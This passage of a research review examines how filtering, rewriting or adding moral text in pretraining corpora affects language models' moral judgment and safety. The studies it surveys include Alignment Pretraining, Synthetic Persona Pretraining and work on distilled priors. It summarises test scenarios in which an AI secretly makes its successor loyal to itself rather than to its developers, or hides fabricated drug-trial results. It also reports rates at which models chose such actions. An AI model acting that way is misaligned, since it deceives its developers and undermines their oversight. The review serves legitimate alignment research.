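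The "any annotator" rule suits an ablation better, because a story that only one reader in three considers moral might still teach a network something about morality. But even this rule fails when every annotator misses a text. Skorski and Landowska cite a comment that calls someone's behaviour "immoral" but that no human annotator had marked.

Cost is not a serious obstacle for a corpus the size of a child's language input. At Claude Sonnet 4's May 2025 price of $3 per million tokens, reading 100 million words would cost about $400, plus the cost of repeating the instructions with each passage.

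### Removing a whole topic

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, combine a word list with a classifier to filter a corpus that would be far too expensive for a large model to read. They wanted to filter about 410 million web documents to remove biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, and kept 6,178 of those terms. The filter searched every document for the terms and sent any document with at least two of them to a small classifier, which decided whether to delete it.

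The word list cleared 91.58% of the documents, so the classifier ran only on the remaining 8.42%. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and deleted the whole 8.42%. On labelled scientific papers, the word list had 98% recall and 58% precision, but precision fell to 44% when the test included web documents.

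Two of their methods would help with filtering out moral content. Nearly all their labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to teach the classifier to recognize the topic in other forms. A moral filter could be trained in the same way, on one incident told as a story, a conversation and a news report. They also repeated a little of the text when training the filtered models, so that every model was trained on the same amount.

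The word list is harder to copy for moral content. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled biology papers were in the dangerous ones. "Phlebovirus" can meet that threshold, but "help", "hit" and "sorry" appear too often in sentences with no moral content. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or following a set of principles. Moral judgment looks more like one of these tendencies, because the evidence for it is spread through so much ordinary text.

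### Hiding words and rewriting passages

Deleting a whole document because of one moral remark wastes a lot of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology. They either left the medical tokens in the model's input but didn't train it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

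Filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering documents did, while preserving more knowledge of biology. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

A moral ablation would need to replace moral words with placeholders, because a model that still receives "cruel" as input can learn what tends to come after it. But if every verdict becomes "that was" followed by a blank, the model can learn which events are followed by blanks, and so which events people judge.

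Rewriting a passage neutrally would lose less social knowledge than deleting it, because the story keeps its characters and physical events. For example, "Tom cruelly tripped Carl, so the teacher made him apologize" could become "Tom tripped Carl, and the teacher talked to him". This should work well for verdicts and moral words. Punishments are harder because the rewriter has to invent something else for the teacher to do. Stories about harm are also difficult, since removing the harm would make them different stories.

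*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a model to change one irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather, while keeping relationships, intentions and outcomes the same and altering no more than about 10% of the text. Neutral rewriting is a related task, but the model has to remove the moral evaluation while keeping the events the same. Nobody appears to have measured how completely a language model can do this.

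The moral judgments of the model that rewrites the passages also affect what gets removed. The result depends on whether it treats "killed" as neutral and "murdered" as moral, and whether it treats "he grabbed the toy" as a criticism. Rewriting may also change the style of the passages. A good control would be to have the same model paraphrase the same passages with their moral content intact, so that the two versions differ only in what the researchers meant to remove.

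### How much gets through

Suppose 2% of a 100-million-word corpus, or 2 million words, is moral content. A filter with 95% recall removes 1.9 million of those words and leaves 100,000. If its precision is 50%, it also removes 1.9 million words of other text, for a total of 3.8 million.

The wrongly deleted words are less than 2% of the corpus, and a matched control can allow for the loss. The 100,000 words left behind, or about 14,000 utterances at seven words each, are a bigger problem because a model may learn from even rare examples. By comparison, Misra and Mahowald's entire corpus contained only 2,448 of the phrases they studied. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in those documents.

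The figure of 100,000 is also optimistic, because it is correct only if the researchers know which words are moral. If their annotators had missed half of the moral content, the corpus would really contain 4 million moral words. A filter that copied the annotators' judgments would still remove 1.9 million, leaving 2.1 million.

The remaining text also wouldn't be a random sample. Filters catch "that was cruel" but miss stories in which readers have to work out who behaved badly. Those stories might teach more per word, because a learner has to connect the outcome with what people intended. Even a neutral retelling can reflect an unstated moral distinction through its choice of details. For example, people tend to mention that Tom didn't see Carl when it matters to whether Tom was at fault.

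Researchers can check for leftover moral content by looking inside the trained model. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish moral from neutral sentences using a model's internal activity. The dataset had 240 pairs, each with one moral and one neutral sentence. In OLMoE, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the best probe was already 92% accurate at the earliest saved checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens of training. Researchers could run the same test on the ablated model and its control.

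A low score would be reassuring, but a high one would be hard to interpret because the probe learns from labelled pairs and might be using ordinary differences in meaning, such as between hitting someone and greeting them. A more direct check would use influence functions, as Dai and colleagues did for grammar, to find the remaining sentences that most affect the model's moral answers. Researchers could then read those sentences to see what the filter had missed.

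### Adding moral text back

Filters will always miss some moral text, so researchers also need to know how much the remaining text matters. In an add-back test, they start with the ablated corpus, replace some of its neutral text with a known amount of moral text, and train a model from scratch. They repeat this with different amounts, such as 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million words, and measure how the error on new moral cases changes. The total word count stays the same, so the learning curve shows the effect of moral text alone.

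The formula for learning curves needs a small change here. If L is the number of moral words the filter missed and d is the number the researchers add, then

E = c + a·(L + d)^(−b)

If the rate b is 0.35 and the filter leaves 100,000 words of moral content in the corpus, adding 1,000 more would reduce the error above the floor by only about 0.3%, which no test could detect. Adding 100,000 would reduce it by 22%, or by 80% if the filter had left only 1,000 words. A curve that stays flat at first and then falls may therefore mean that the "clean" corpus wasn't clean, and the number of added words at which it starts to fall gives a rough estimate of how much the filter missed.

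An error curve can start flat because the filter missed some moral content, or because the network needs a minimum amount of evidence before it learns anything. Researchers could test which explanation is right by repeating the experiment with a stricter filter. If the error then starts to fall at smaller doses, the missed content was probably responsible.

The most natural text to add back is the text the filter removed, since it shows what ordinary moral talk can teach, but its contents are hard to control. Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026) offer a more controlled source in *TF1-EN-3M*, a set of 3 million short fables for children aged 4 to 7. They filled six slots (character, trait, setting, conflict, resolution and moral) from lists of 100 options each, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write a fable of about 250 words from each resulting combination. The whole set cost $405. A dose of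 100,000 words would take about 400 fables and cost around five cents to generate.

The slots let researchers vary one thing at a time. They could generate the same stories with and without the moral, or use only ten morals and see whether the network generalizes to the other ninety. To take out the moral content, they would also need to change the resolutions, since one option, "the trickster is exposed", is a punishment. There is no slot for intention, so the fables aren't designed to teach the difference between means and side effects. Researchers could add one, with options for harm that a character plans, foresees or causes by accident.

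The fables also reflect the moral assumptions of the model that generated them. Nadăș and colleagues wrote the lists, but Llama generated the details of each story, including how a greedy fox behaves and what makes the other animals forgive it. As with any teacher model, good results would show what carefully prepared instruction can teach, not what children could learn from what they happen to overhear. Adding back fables in one run and an equal amount of ordinary moral talk in another would show how large that difference is.

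## What models trained on altered moral content have shown

A literature search found no study that removes moral content from a training corpus, trains a new model on the rest and tests its moral judgment, though one may exist. The closest experiments it found remove text about AI or harmful subjects, insert moral commentary, or train a small model on a single kind of book.

Studies of unaltered models can't replace the missing experiment. Yu and colleagues found moral distinctions in base models, but they did not change the pretraining text to see which part was responsible. Farid and colleagues found that the phrases OLMo-2-32B shared with its training text appeared mostly in its reasoning and explanations, not in its final decisions. The model might have reused arguments from the text without copying the decisions, but a decision of one or two words is also too short to produce a match.

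### Removing and adding text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text. They left one model's text unfiltered. For another, they deleted documents that discussed AI or that portrayed intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 negatively, and replaced them by repeating other documents. The filter flagged 9.3% of the web text. The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

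The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant has to choose between two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The generated training documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

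| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples lowered the rate on article questions by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for filtering, and worked about as well with filtered text as with unfiltered text. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points and made no difference on textbook questions.

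Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model preferred the good action only slightly, while the filtered model clearly preferred it. The filtered model had read very little about how AI systems behave, so it probably drew on text about people deceiving, obeying and betraying each other. If so, it succeeded without direct evidence, as models did in the grammar experiments, but its indirect evidence included nearly all the moral discussion on the web. It may also have relied on wording, since descriptions of good actions often sound more agreeable than descriptions of bad ones.

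The good examples, by contrast, gave direct evidence on each article question, in about 2,800 documents totaling roughly 1.5 million words. Together, the good documents were about forty times as long as everything a child hears by early adolescence. The drop from 40% to 6% on textbook questions is more interesting because no documents covered those situations. Even so, both sets of questions are about AI safety, come from the same model and offer the same kind of choice. A model could do well on both by learning that AI assistants defer to their developers, without learning anything about why deception is wrong.

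A matched control would make the filtering result more convincing. Filtering out documents that discuss AI removed nearly a tenth of the corpus, including much of the web's writing about technology and science fiction. A model trained after removing an equal amount of other technology writing would show how much of the 14-point drop came from the missing discussion of AI. Each run took about 20,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, so Tice and colleagues didn't have the compute to repeat the runs and measure how much the results vary by chance.

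The differences partly survived post-training, which was the same for all four models. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action on 34% of article questions, while the model trained on good examples chose it on 9%. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later.

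They call the tendencies a base model brings to post-training its "alignment prior". The model learned this prior from text describing the behaviour in question, so it isn't the kind of moral prior that nativists and empiricists disagree about. It is closer to the expectation about new rules that, according to Ayars and Nichols, people form from the rules they already know.

### Inserting moral reflections into ordinary documents

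Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added moral commentary to web text on all kinds of subjects. They had a language model write first-person reflections on 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Each reflection interrupts the document at a random point and cites the relevant articles from a charter of 35 on matters such as dignity, honesty and power. The reflections average 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the 500 billion tokens of training text. About half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had scored as harmful, and the rest from a random sample of harmless ones.

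The researchers trained five models with 3 billion parameters:

- an unfiltered model with no reflections
- a filtered model that learned nothing from the documents scored as harmful, which made up 5.5% of the text
- a model with reflections throughout pretraining
- a model with reflections only in the final stage of pretraining
- a model with reflections throughout and again in the final stage.

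They also trained smaller versions with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then post-trained all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answers followed the charter. Even the models without reflections had therefore learned something about the charter before the tests.

One test has 678 questions, each with four actions, only one of which complies with the charter. In one question, Sam, a healthy 25-year-old, has passed every required screening and decided to donate a kidney to a stranger. Sam's brother, who is helping with the paperwork, is uneasy. Under the charter's article on autonomy, the right answer is to complete the forms as Sam decided. The wrong answers include asking for another psychological evaluation and telling Sam only about donors who later had kidney trouble. The charter seems close to ordinary morality, since a larger model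 answered 94% of a sample of 240 questions correctly without seeing the charter.

Among the smaller models, the one with reflections throughout scored 37%, the filtered one 30%, the one with late reflections 28% and the unfiltered one 26%. Guessing would give 25%. The 4-point difference between the filtered and unfiltered models could be chance. Among the larger models, reflections throughout raised the score from 55.2% to 66.7%, and the filtered model did worse than the one with late reflections.

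Filtering also did little to change what the larger models prioritized. Minder and colleagues inferred each model's ranking of 16 values from its choices in moral dilemmas. The filtered and unfiltered models both ranked learning and creativity highest and privacy and freedom lowest. The two models trained with reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest.

The filter targeted harmful content rather than moral content, so this result does not show that moral evidence is unimportant. The filter was also inaccurate: when Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had scored as most harmful, it found 61% of them harmless. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records. A filter like this removes some cruelty and a lot of unrelated text but leaves in most advice columns, sermons and apologies.

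The reflections had a greater effect on the larger model's choices in dilemmas about AI. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Reflections throughout pretraining reduced the rate of risky choices by 2.2 percentage points in the smaller model and 18.2 in the larger one. Minder and colleagues first checked the dilemmas' existing labels for risky actions, found only 42.8% clearly correct, and used only those.

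The larger model trained on about five times as many reflections as the smaller one, as well as more ordinary text. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of moral content, and comparisons between existing models have the same problem. More ordinary text alone might be expected to make reflections less useful, since it gives a model more chances to learn the same lessons without them.

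### What the reflections taught

Some further experiments on the smaller models come close to matched controls. In one, Minder and colleagues replaced the reflections with plain summaries of the documents. The resulting model did about as well on the charter test as one trained without added text, so the benefit of the reflections didn't come merely from training on extra text written by a stronger model.

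However, moral reflections in the third person also brought almost no benefit on the charter test. If the model had mainly been learning what is right and wrong, the choice of first or third person should have mattered much less. The assistant that the model later plays in post-training speaks in the first person, so the model was probably learning how that character behaves. The differences between these small models are modest, and larger ones might learn more from third-person text.

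Minder and colleagues also tested whether values learned in pretraining survive when post-training leaves them out. For each of five articles in the charter, they removed every post-training conversation that cited it, then gave the model prompts that called for it. The model with reflections throughout cited the missing articles 21% as often, on average, as it did after full post-training. It cited four of the five at least sometimes, and the fifth had rarely appeared in the pretraining reflections. The unfiltered model never cited a missing article.

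Nothing in the unfiltered model's training indicated that the missing article existed, so it was bound to score zero. The 21% shows that something learned in pretraining can reappear in an assistant's answers without further examples. It doesn't show that the model generalized to an unfamiliar moral principle, because the reflections had cited all five articles. To test that, researchers would have to leave an article out of both stages and see whether the model still judged the relevant cases correctly. For example, they could ask about Sam's kidney after training a model on no reflections or answers about autonomy. Even then, the ordinary web text in its training data would have included plenty about autonomy.

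### Safe behaviour and moral judgment

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed the training text to make a 1.7-billion-parameter model safer. They scored web documents for harmfulness and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful ones to explain the risks. They also turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and rewrote those dialogues as educational articles with a moral lesson. They inserted a tag that marked harmful passages so the model could avoid producing similar text. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

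These changes added moral evidence to the corpus. One original document was a web page about a postcard of a lynching, with hardly any text beyond a caption. In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that people did very hurtful things and that everyone deserves kindness. The rewritten documents came to about 100 billion tokens, hundreds of times as many words as a child hears by early adolescence. The resulting corpus had less harmful text and far more explicit moral instruction, so training on it can't show what a model learns without such instruction.

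The safety test also measures something narrower than moral judgment. A model that refused every request involving a killing would look very safe but might treat the sidetrack and footbridge cases the same.

Minder and colleagues' results suggest that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can change without much change in its moral judgment. When they altered their finished models to suppress refusals, all the models became much easier to misuse, but those trained with reflections from the start kept most of their lead on the charter test and the dilemmas. Adding more safety examples to post-training improved resistance to misuse but barely changed the models' moral choices. A researcher who used only a safety test could therefore miss a change in moral judgment or infer one that hadn't happened.

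### Why safe text alone did not produce a safe model

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used Maini and colleagues' materials to study timing. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with text classified as safe, and they added the rewritten documents and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

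Before any post-training, the models that started on the added material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest under ordinary use. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This may be because its training data included too little about harm for it to recognize a harmful request, or because the data included no refusals. None of the four models trained on web text in its original form, so the comparison doesn't show whether filtering made the safe-text model worse or the added material made the others better.

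Minder and colleagues provide some evidence that harmful text itself matters. In one of their smaller models, they kept the reflections but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them, and most of the benefit on the charter test disappeared. A model plausibly learns less from a comment on cruelty if it has learned little about cruelty. But the model also learned from less text overall, and they did not report a control that lost an equal amount of harmless text.

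Stories about cruelty provide evidence of what hurts people and, through other characters' reactions, of what people condemn. A moral ablation that filters out harmful text removes only part of each kind of evidence.

### Early and late moral text

The studies disagree about whether it matters when moral text appears in training. In Sam and colleagues' study, the best time to introduce the added material depended on the test. Models that started on it in the middle of training did best under ordinary use, but starting at the beginning was best when the researchers used the harmfulness tag to steer the model's output. After further training on mathematics problems, the models that had started on the material at the beginning or after 20% of training were the safest under ordinary use. Starting earlier also made harmful and safe text easier to tell apart in the models' internal activity.

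The models that started on the added material earlier were also trained on more of it, so it is hard to attribute the benefits of starting at the beginning to timing alone. The larger amount can't explain why a later start was sometimes better, though.

Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples late in training worked almost as well as including them from the beginning, and took about a tenth as much generated text. They trained their unfiltered model on a final 1 billion tokens, half of them good examples, before post-training. After post-training, this model chose the bad action on 15.2% of article questions, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples from the beginning.

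Minder and colleagues found nearly the reverse for moral choices. Reflections in the final stage of training were enough to make a model resist misuse, but they didn't change its values or improve its choices in dilemmas. The researchers used the same reflections for the models that saw them early and those that saw them late, so the amount of moral text doesn't explain the difference.

The two results may be compatible, because Tice and colleagues' documents described almost exactly the situations in the article questions, and a model can probably learn a specific answer late in training from thousands of examples. Minder and colleagues' reflections were about whatever each web document covered, so the model had to learn something more general and apply it to dilemmas about AI. This may require moral text alongside everything else the model is learning. Nobody has tested this explanation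 directly, which would require varying when the model sees direct and indirect evidence in the same experiment.

Repeating part of a model's training with altered text, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, takes much less compute than training from scratch. But if early moral text matters most, researchers who start an ablation from a partly trained model will underestimate that text's importance.

### How early text changes later learning

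Minder and colleagues found that the reflections made little difference until post-training, their most relevant result for the debate over priors. At the end of pretraining, the larger model with reflections throughout scored 52.1% on the charter test and the unfiltered model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. After identical post-training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. On the dilemmas, the gap between the models grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points.

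So the two models learned different things from the same later data. The reflections may have given one model something like an overhypothesis, a general expectation about how the assistant behaves, that helped it learn more from each conversation. Or that model may already have had the values and needed post-training to express them as an assistant. The benefit on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers resembled the reflections, which fits both explanations.

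Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a similar dependence on the starting point. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use those scores to train assistants. It usually starts as a language model and then learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The researchers compared how ten reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models tended to score words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while Gemma-based models tended to favor words about love and relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way.

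To rule out differences in later training, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With one set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. With another source of data, largely removing the gap took around 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from the others after 100,000 or so comparisons.

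A model's initial bias can persist through tens of thousands of examples, though more data can sometimes overcome it. The study doesn't identify what caused the bias, because Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, size and design, and Christian and colleagues altered none of these before pretraining. Ranking "freedom" above "love" is also very different from judging whether someone acted wrongly. A version of this experiment with an ablated model and its matched control could show whether removing moral text changes how many examples a model needs to learn a new moral rule.

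### Models trained on one kind of book

A small corpus is easier to understand and control than a web crawl. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontë sisters and George Eliot. The novels contain about 7.6 million tokens, roughly as many words as a child hears in one to three years. They are full of marriage, duty and disgrace, so the experiment tests what a model learns from morally rich text rather than the effect of removing it.

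Mahran and Simbeck looked for 11 concepts inside the model, using a second network to separate its internal activity into simpler features. They ran 665 short prompts such as "His wife" through the model and checked which features responded to which concepts. Gender, marriage, family and society had many features, while duty had few of its own and scandal had one. Features for marriage overlapped strongly with those for wealth and society but only weakly with those for love, which Mahran and Simbeck say fits how the novels treat marriage.

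Without a model trained on other books, it is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from the novels. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that the choice of prompts also affects it, and they found scandal hard to capture in a short phrase. They didn't ask the model to judge anyone's conduct, and it might not have understood the question if they had. In one sample of its writing, a character tells someone not to go to church and then hopes the same person won't be able to stay.

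Training a second model on different books would provide a comparison, but the test would need many questions. Suppose researchers trained one small model on philosophy and scripture and another on adventure novels, then gave both 100 moral questions with two possible answers each. A model that guessed could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the two models' scores would need to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

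The choice of books is another problem, and more questions wouldn't solve it. Scripture and adventure novels differ in vocabulary, sentence length and subject as well as in how openly they discuss morality. Adventure novels also contain plenty of moral evidence, since their characters keep promises, betray friends and take revenge. Researchers could get a cleaner comparison by training both models on the same adventure novels, with the moral passages rewritten neutrally for one and only paraphrased for the other.

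## Building moral structure into a network before it sees scarce data

Researchers can change the training text to find out what a network learns about morality from it. To measure how much less text a network would need with an innate moral faculty, they also need a network that has a similar bias before it sees the text it will learn from. Adding moral commentary to pretraining, as Minder and colleagues did, doesn't produce such a network, because the commentary is more training data.

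A network stores what it has learned in millions of numbers, and nobody knows which of them to change by hand to bias it toward moral rules about means and side effects. It is much easier to build this bias into a Bayesian model. The designer lists the hypotheses and their starting probabilities, and the model updates those probabilities as examples come in. But ordinary language allows far too many hypotheses for such a model to search.

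McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, copied the bias of a Bayesian model into a neural network. Their method, inductive bias distillation, works like this:

1. Researchers write the bias as a probabilistic model that generates tasks. Tasks that fit the bias come up often and others rarely.
2. They sample thousands of small tasks from it.
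3. They train a network on these tasks in a way that makes it quicker to learn the next one. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.
4. They train the resulting network on the real data.

In McCoy and Griffiths' experiment, each task was to learn a tiny artificial language, a set of strings that follow a rule. One language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. It resembles English phrases like "under the vase on the table in the library", where prepositions and nouns alternate. Their model built languages from a small set of operations, such as joining, choosing, repeating, and keeping two parts of a string matched, and it favoured languages that need few operations to define. They sampled 25,000 languages and used them to train an LSTM. They also tried transformers, but the distillation worked less well, which is a drawback because most BabyLM entries are transformers.

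### The inner and outer loops

The meta-learning algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. It uses one training loop inside another to search for starting settings from which a network can learn any of the sampled tasks quickly.

In the inner loop, a temporary copy of the network learns one task in the ordinary way. If θ is the network's starting settings and α is the size of each adjustment, one step of the copy's training is

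θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_train(θ)

L_train is the copy's error on the training examples, and ∇ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, so the copy moves the opposite way. In the outer loop, the algorithm tests the trained copy on new examples of the same task and adjusts the original network:

θ ← θ − γ · ∇L_test(θ′)

The algorithm calculates how the trained copy's error depends on the original settings, θ. It then adjusts θ so that a copy starting from the new values would have done better after training, discards the old copy, and begins the next task. McCoy and Griffiths trained each copy on between 10 and 200 strings and tested it on 1,000.

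Suppose a network has one setting, and its error on a task is the squared distance between that setting and the task's best value. With α at 0.25, each inner step covers half of the remaining distance. If the best value is 4 for half of the sampled tasks and 6 for the other half, the outer loop settles on a starting value of 5. On a new task whose best value is 6, one step moves the setting from 5 to 5.5, while one step from 0 reaches only 3.

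Training a network on the combined text of all 25,000 languages worked much worse than MAML. Combined training optimizes the network's settings to do reasonably well on every language, whereas MAML optimizes them to make each language easy to learn.

### What the bias was worth

McCoy and Griffiths tested the distilled network on 56 artificial languages it had not practised on, giving it between 1 and 10,000 example strings. It did nearly as well as a Bayesian model, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples to match the Bayesian model. The distilled bias therefore had a data-equivalence factor of roughly 10 on this test. The distilled network also took at most five minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model sometimes took a week.

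They then trained both networks on 8.6 million words parents had said to children, a corpus far too large for the Bayesian model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each point, so lower is better. The ordinary network scored 19.75 and the distilled one 19.66. The difference was tiny, though consistent across 40 runs of each network.

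The bias helped more when there was less text. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that it lowered perplexity from 23.4 to 22.7 with half the corpus. The largest improvement, from 57.4 to 51.2, came in a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the corpus, or about 270,000 words.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the data-equivalence factor for English. Training on the full corpus instead of half lowered the ordinary network's perplexity from 23.4 to 19.75. If perplexity falls at a steady rate with each doubling of the text, the distilled bias was worth about 13% more text at half the corpus and about 2% more at the full corpus, far less than ten times as much.

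Tests of grammar show a similarly small benefit. The distilled network did better on all four sets of minimal pairs, but by less than 1.5 percentage points. On two of the sets, much of the gain came from sentences with stacked phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without those sentences, the lead disappeared on one set and shrank to half a point on the other. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the 2025 paper, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. The estimate above supports that criticism but does not affect the result for artificial languages.

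The benefit probably shrank for two reasons. The bias was about strings of at most ten different symbols, which are very different from English. McCoy and Griffiths also had to replace the layers that handle individual words with random layers, because the corpus contained 17,096 different words. A moral prior distilled from simplified cases would face both problems if researchers then trained the network on ordinary text.

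### Learning rules from a few labelled cases

A moral rule sorts acts into wrong and permissible, so learning one is more like learning a category than learning a grammar. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) applied distillation to category learning. They sampled 10,000 rules over yes-or-no features, such as "green or a triangle", from a model that favoured short rules. They then trained a network on these rules and compared it with people in classic experiments.

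In one experiment, people saw nine labelled objects and then judged whether each of the 16 possible objects belonged to the category. The distilled network's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers. An ordinary network accounted for none of it, because it gave every object the same 52% chance of belonging. This is a weak baseline, since an ordinary network that has learned nothing from nine examples may just need more passes over them.

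The distilled network did much worse on a category whose members had either both or neither of two features. It accounted for 56% of the variation in people's final answers, compared with 95% for the Bayesian model whose bias it had copied. Marinescu and colleagues think the network did poorly because the rule takes a long formula to write down, so the sampling model rarely produced similar rules for the network to train on. This is a serious limitation for morality, because a network distilled from mostly short moral rules might learn "don't hit" quickly but get little help with the complicated rules that Mikhail stresses, such as those on negligence.

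### Whether distillation installs a prior

To check that their network had acquired the intended bias, McCoy and Griffiths left one operation at a time out of its practice. As they expected, a network that had never practised on repetition needed more examples to learn artificial languages that use it. For English, they had predicted that practice with matched strings would make a network expect a sentence to be repeated, the way parents often repeat theirs. The distilled networks did expect this more than ordinary ones, but leaving out the matching operation made no difference. McCoy and Griffiths concluded that distillation reliably gives a network the intended bias for tasks like the sampled ones, but that its effects elsewhere are harder to predict.

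Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, question even the first part of that conclusion. They generated 5,000 artificial languages and had some networks practise mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complicated ones. Both groups generalized about equally well, although the second group should have done worse if distillation copies a preference for simple rules. Networks that practised on a single well-chosen language, such as the one containing abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc, did at least as well as those that practised on all 5,000.

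Goodale and colleagues suggest that the networks learn reusable mechanisms, such as a way of counting, rather than a preference among rules. They support this with the finding that GRUs, a related type of network that can't learn to count in this way, gained nothing from the same practice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they didn't look inside the networks for a counter. They also acknowledge that their "complicated" condition favoured languages of medium complexity. But their explanation also fits McCoy and Griffiths' check, since a network that never practised on repetition would lack a mechanism for it.

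Being able to represent the difference between a means and a side effect is not a moral prior unless the learner also expects moral rules to depend on that difference. If distillation instils such abilities but not such expectations, a network that has practised on moral rules may learn faster for reasons that both sides of the dispute over innate morality accept.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) make a different objection, that MAML only gives the network favourable starting weights. A Bayesian learner weighs every hypothesis against its prior for as long as it learns. Once the distilled network starts on real data, training only reduces its error on that data, and nothing pulls it back towards the bias.

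The network with one setting shows why this could be a problem. Suppose the best value is 6, but a few unrepresentative examples point to 8. Starting from 5, the network moves to 6.5, then 7.25, and keeps going towards 8. It does best if it stops after one step, because 6.5 is the closest it gets to 6. A Bayesian learner would settle somewhere between its prior and the examples, however long it ran.

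McCoy and Griffiths trained their networks for 6 to 15 passes over the examples, depending on the number of examples. When Well and colleagues continued training one of the published networks to 55 passes, its error on the training strings kept falling while its error on new strings rose. The rise was clearest for languages in which few of the test strings had also appeared in training.

They also argue that the original test was too easy, because it used only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the network had already seen. They gave the network a stricter test on a language whose strings each have some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the original test, but on the stricter one it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to 38 As. Training on 100,000 strings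 raised that limit to 45, whereas the Bayesian model had learned the actual rule, which works for any number of As.

Well and colleagues are right that a learner with the correct rule would not behave this way. But the network, trained on ten strings with at most four As, was correct up to 51 As, so it had not just memorized its examples. They compared the network with the Bayesian model, which doesn't show how much distillation improved on an ordinary network. McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on a draft of the comment but do not appear to have published a reply.

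A favourable starting point still counts as an inductive bias here because it affects which generalization the network reaches from the same data, but its effect can wear off during training. Anyone measuring a data-equivalence factor should therefore test both networks throughout training and use a separate set of cases to decide when to stop each one. The final test should also include cases more complicated than any in training. A network might handle means and side effects in stories with one goal and one victim but fail when the plan has four steps, much as this one failed on long strings.

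### What a moral version would sample from

To distill a moral prior, researchers would need a model that generates moral rules or moral outlooks. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose one in which people differ in how much weight they give to the interests of family, friends, their own group and strangers. The person deciding counts a benefit to someone else as partly their own, in proportion to that weight. In the model, a child infers these weights from watching someone make a few decisions, and can then predict decisions about people neither the child nor the decision-maker has met.

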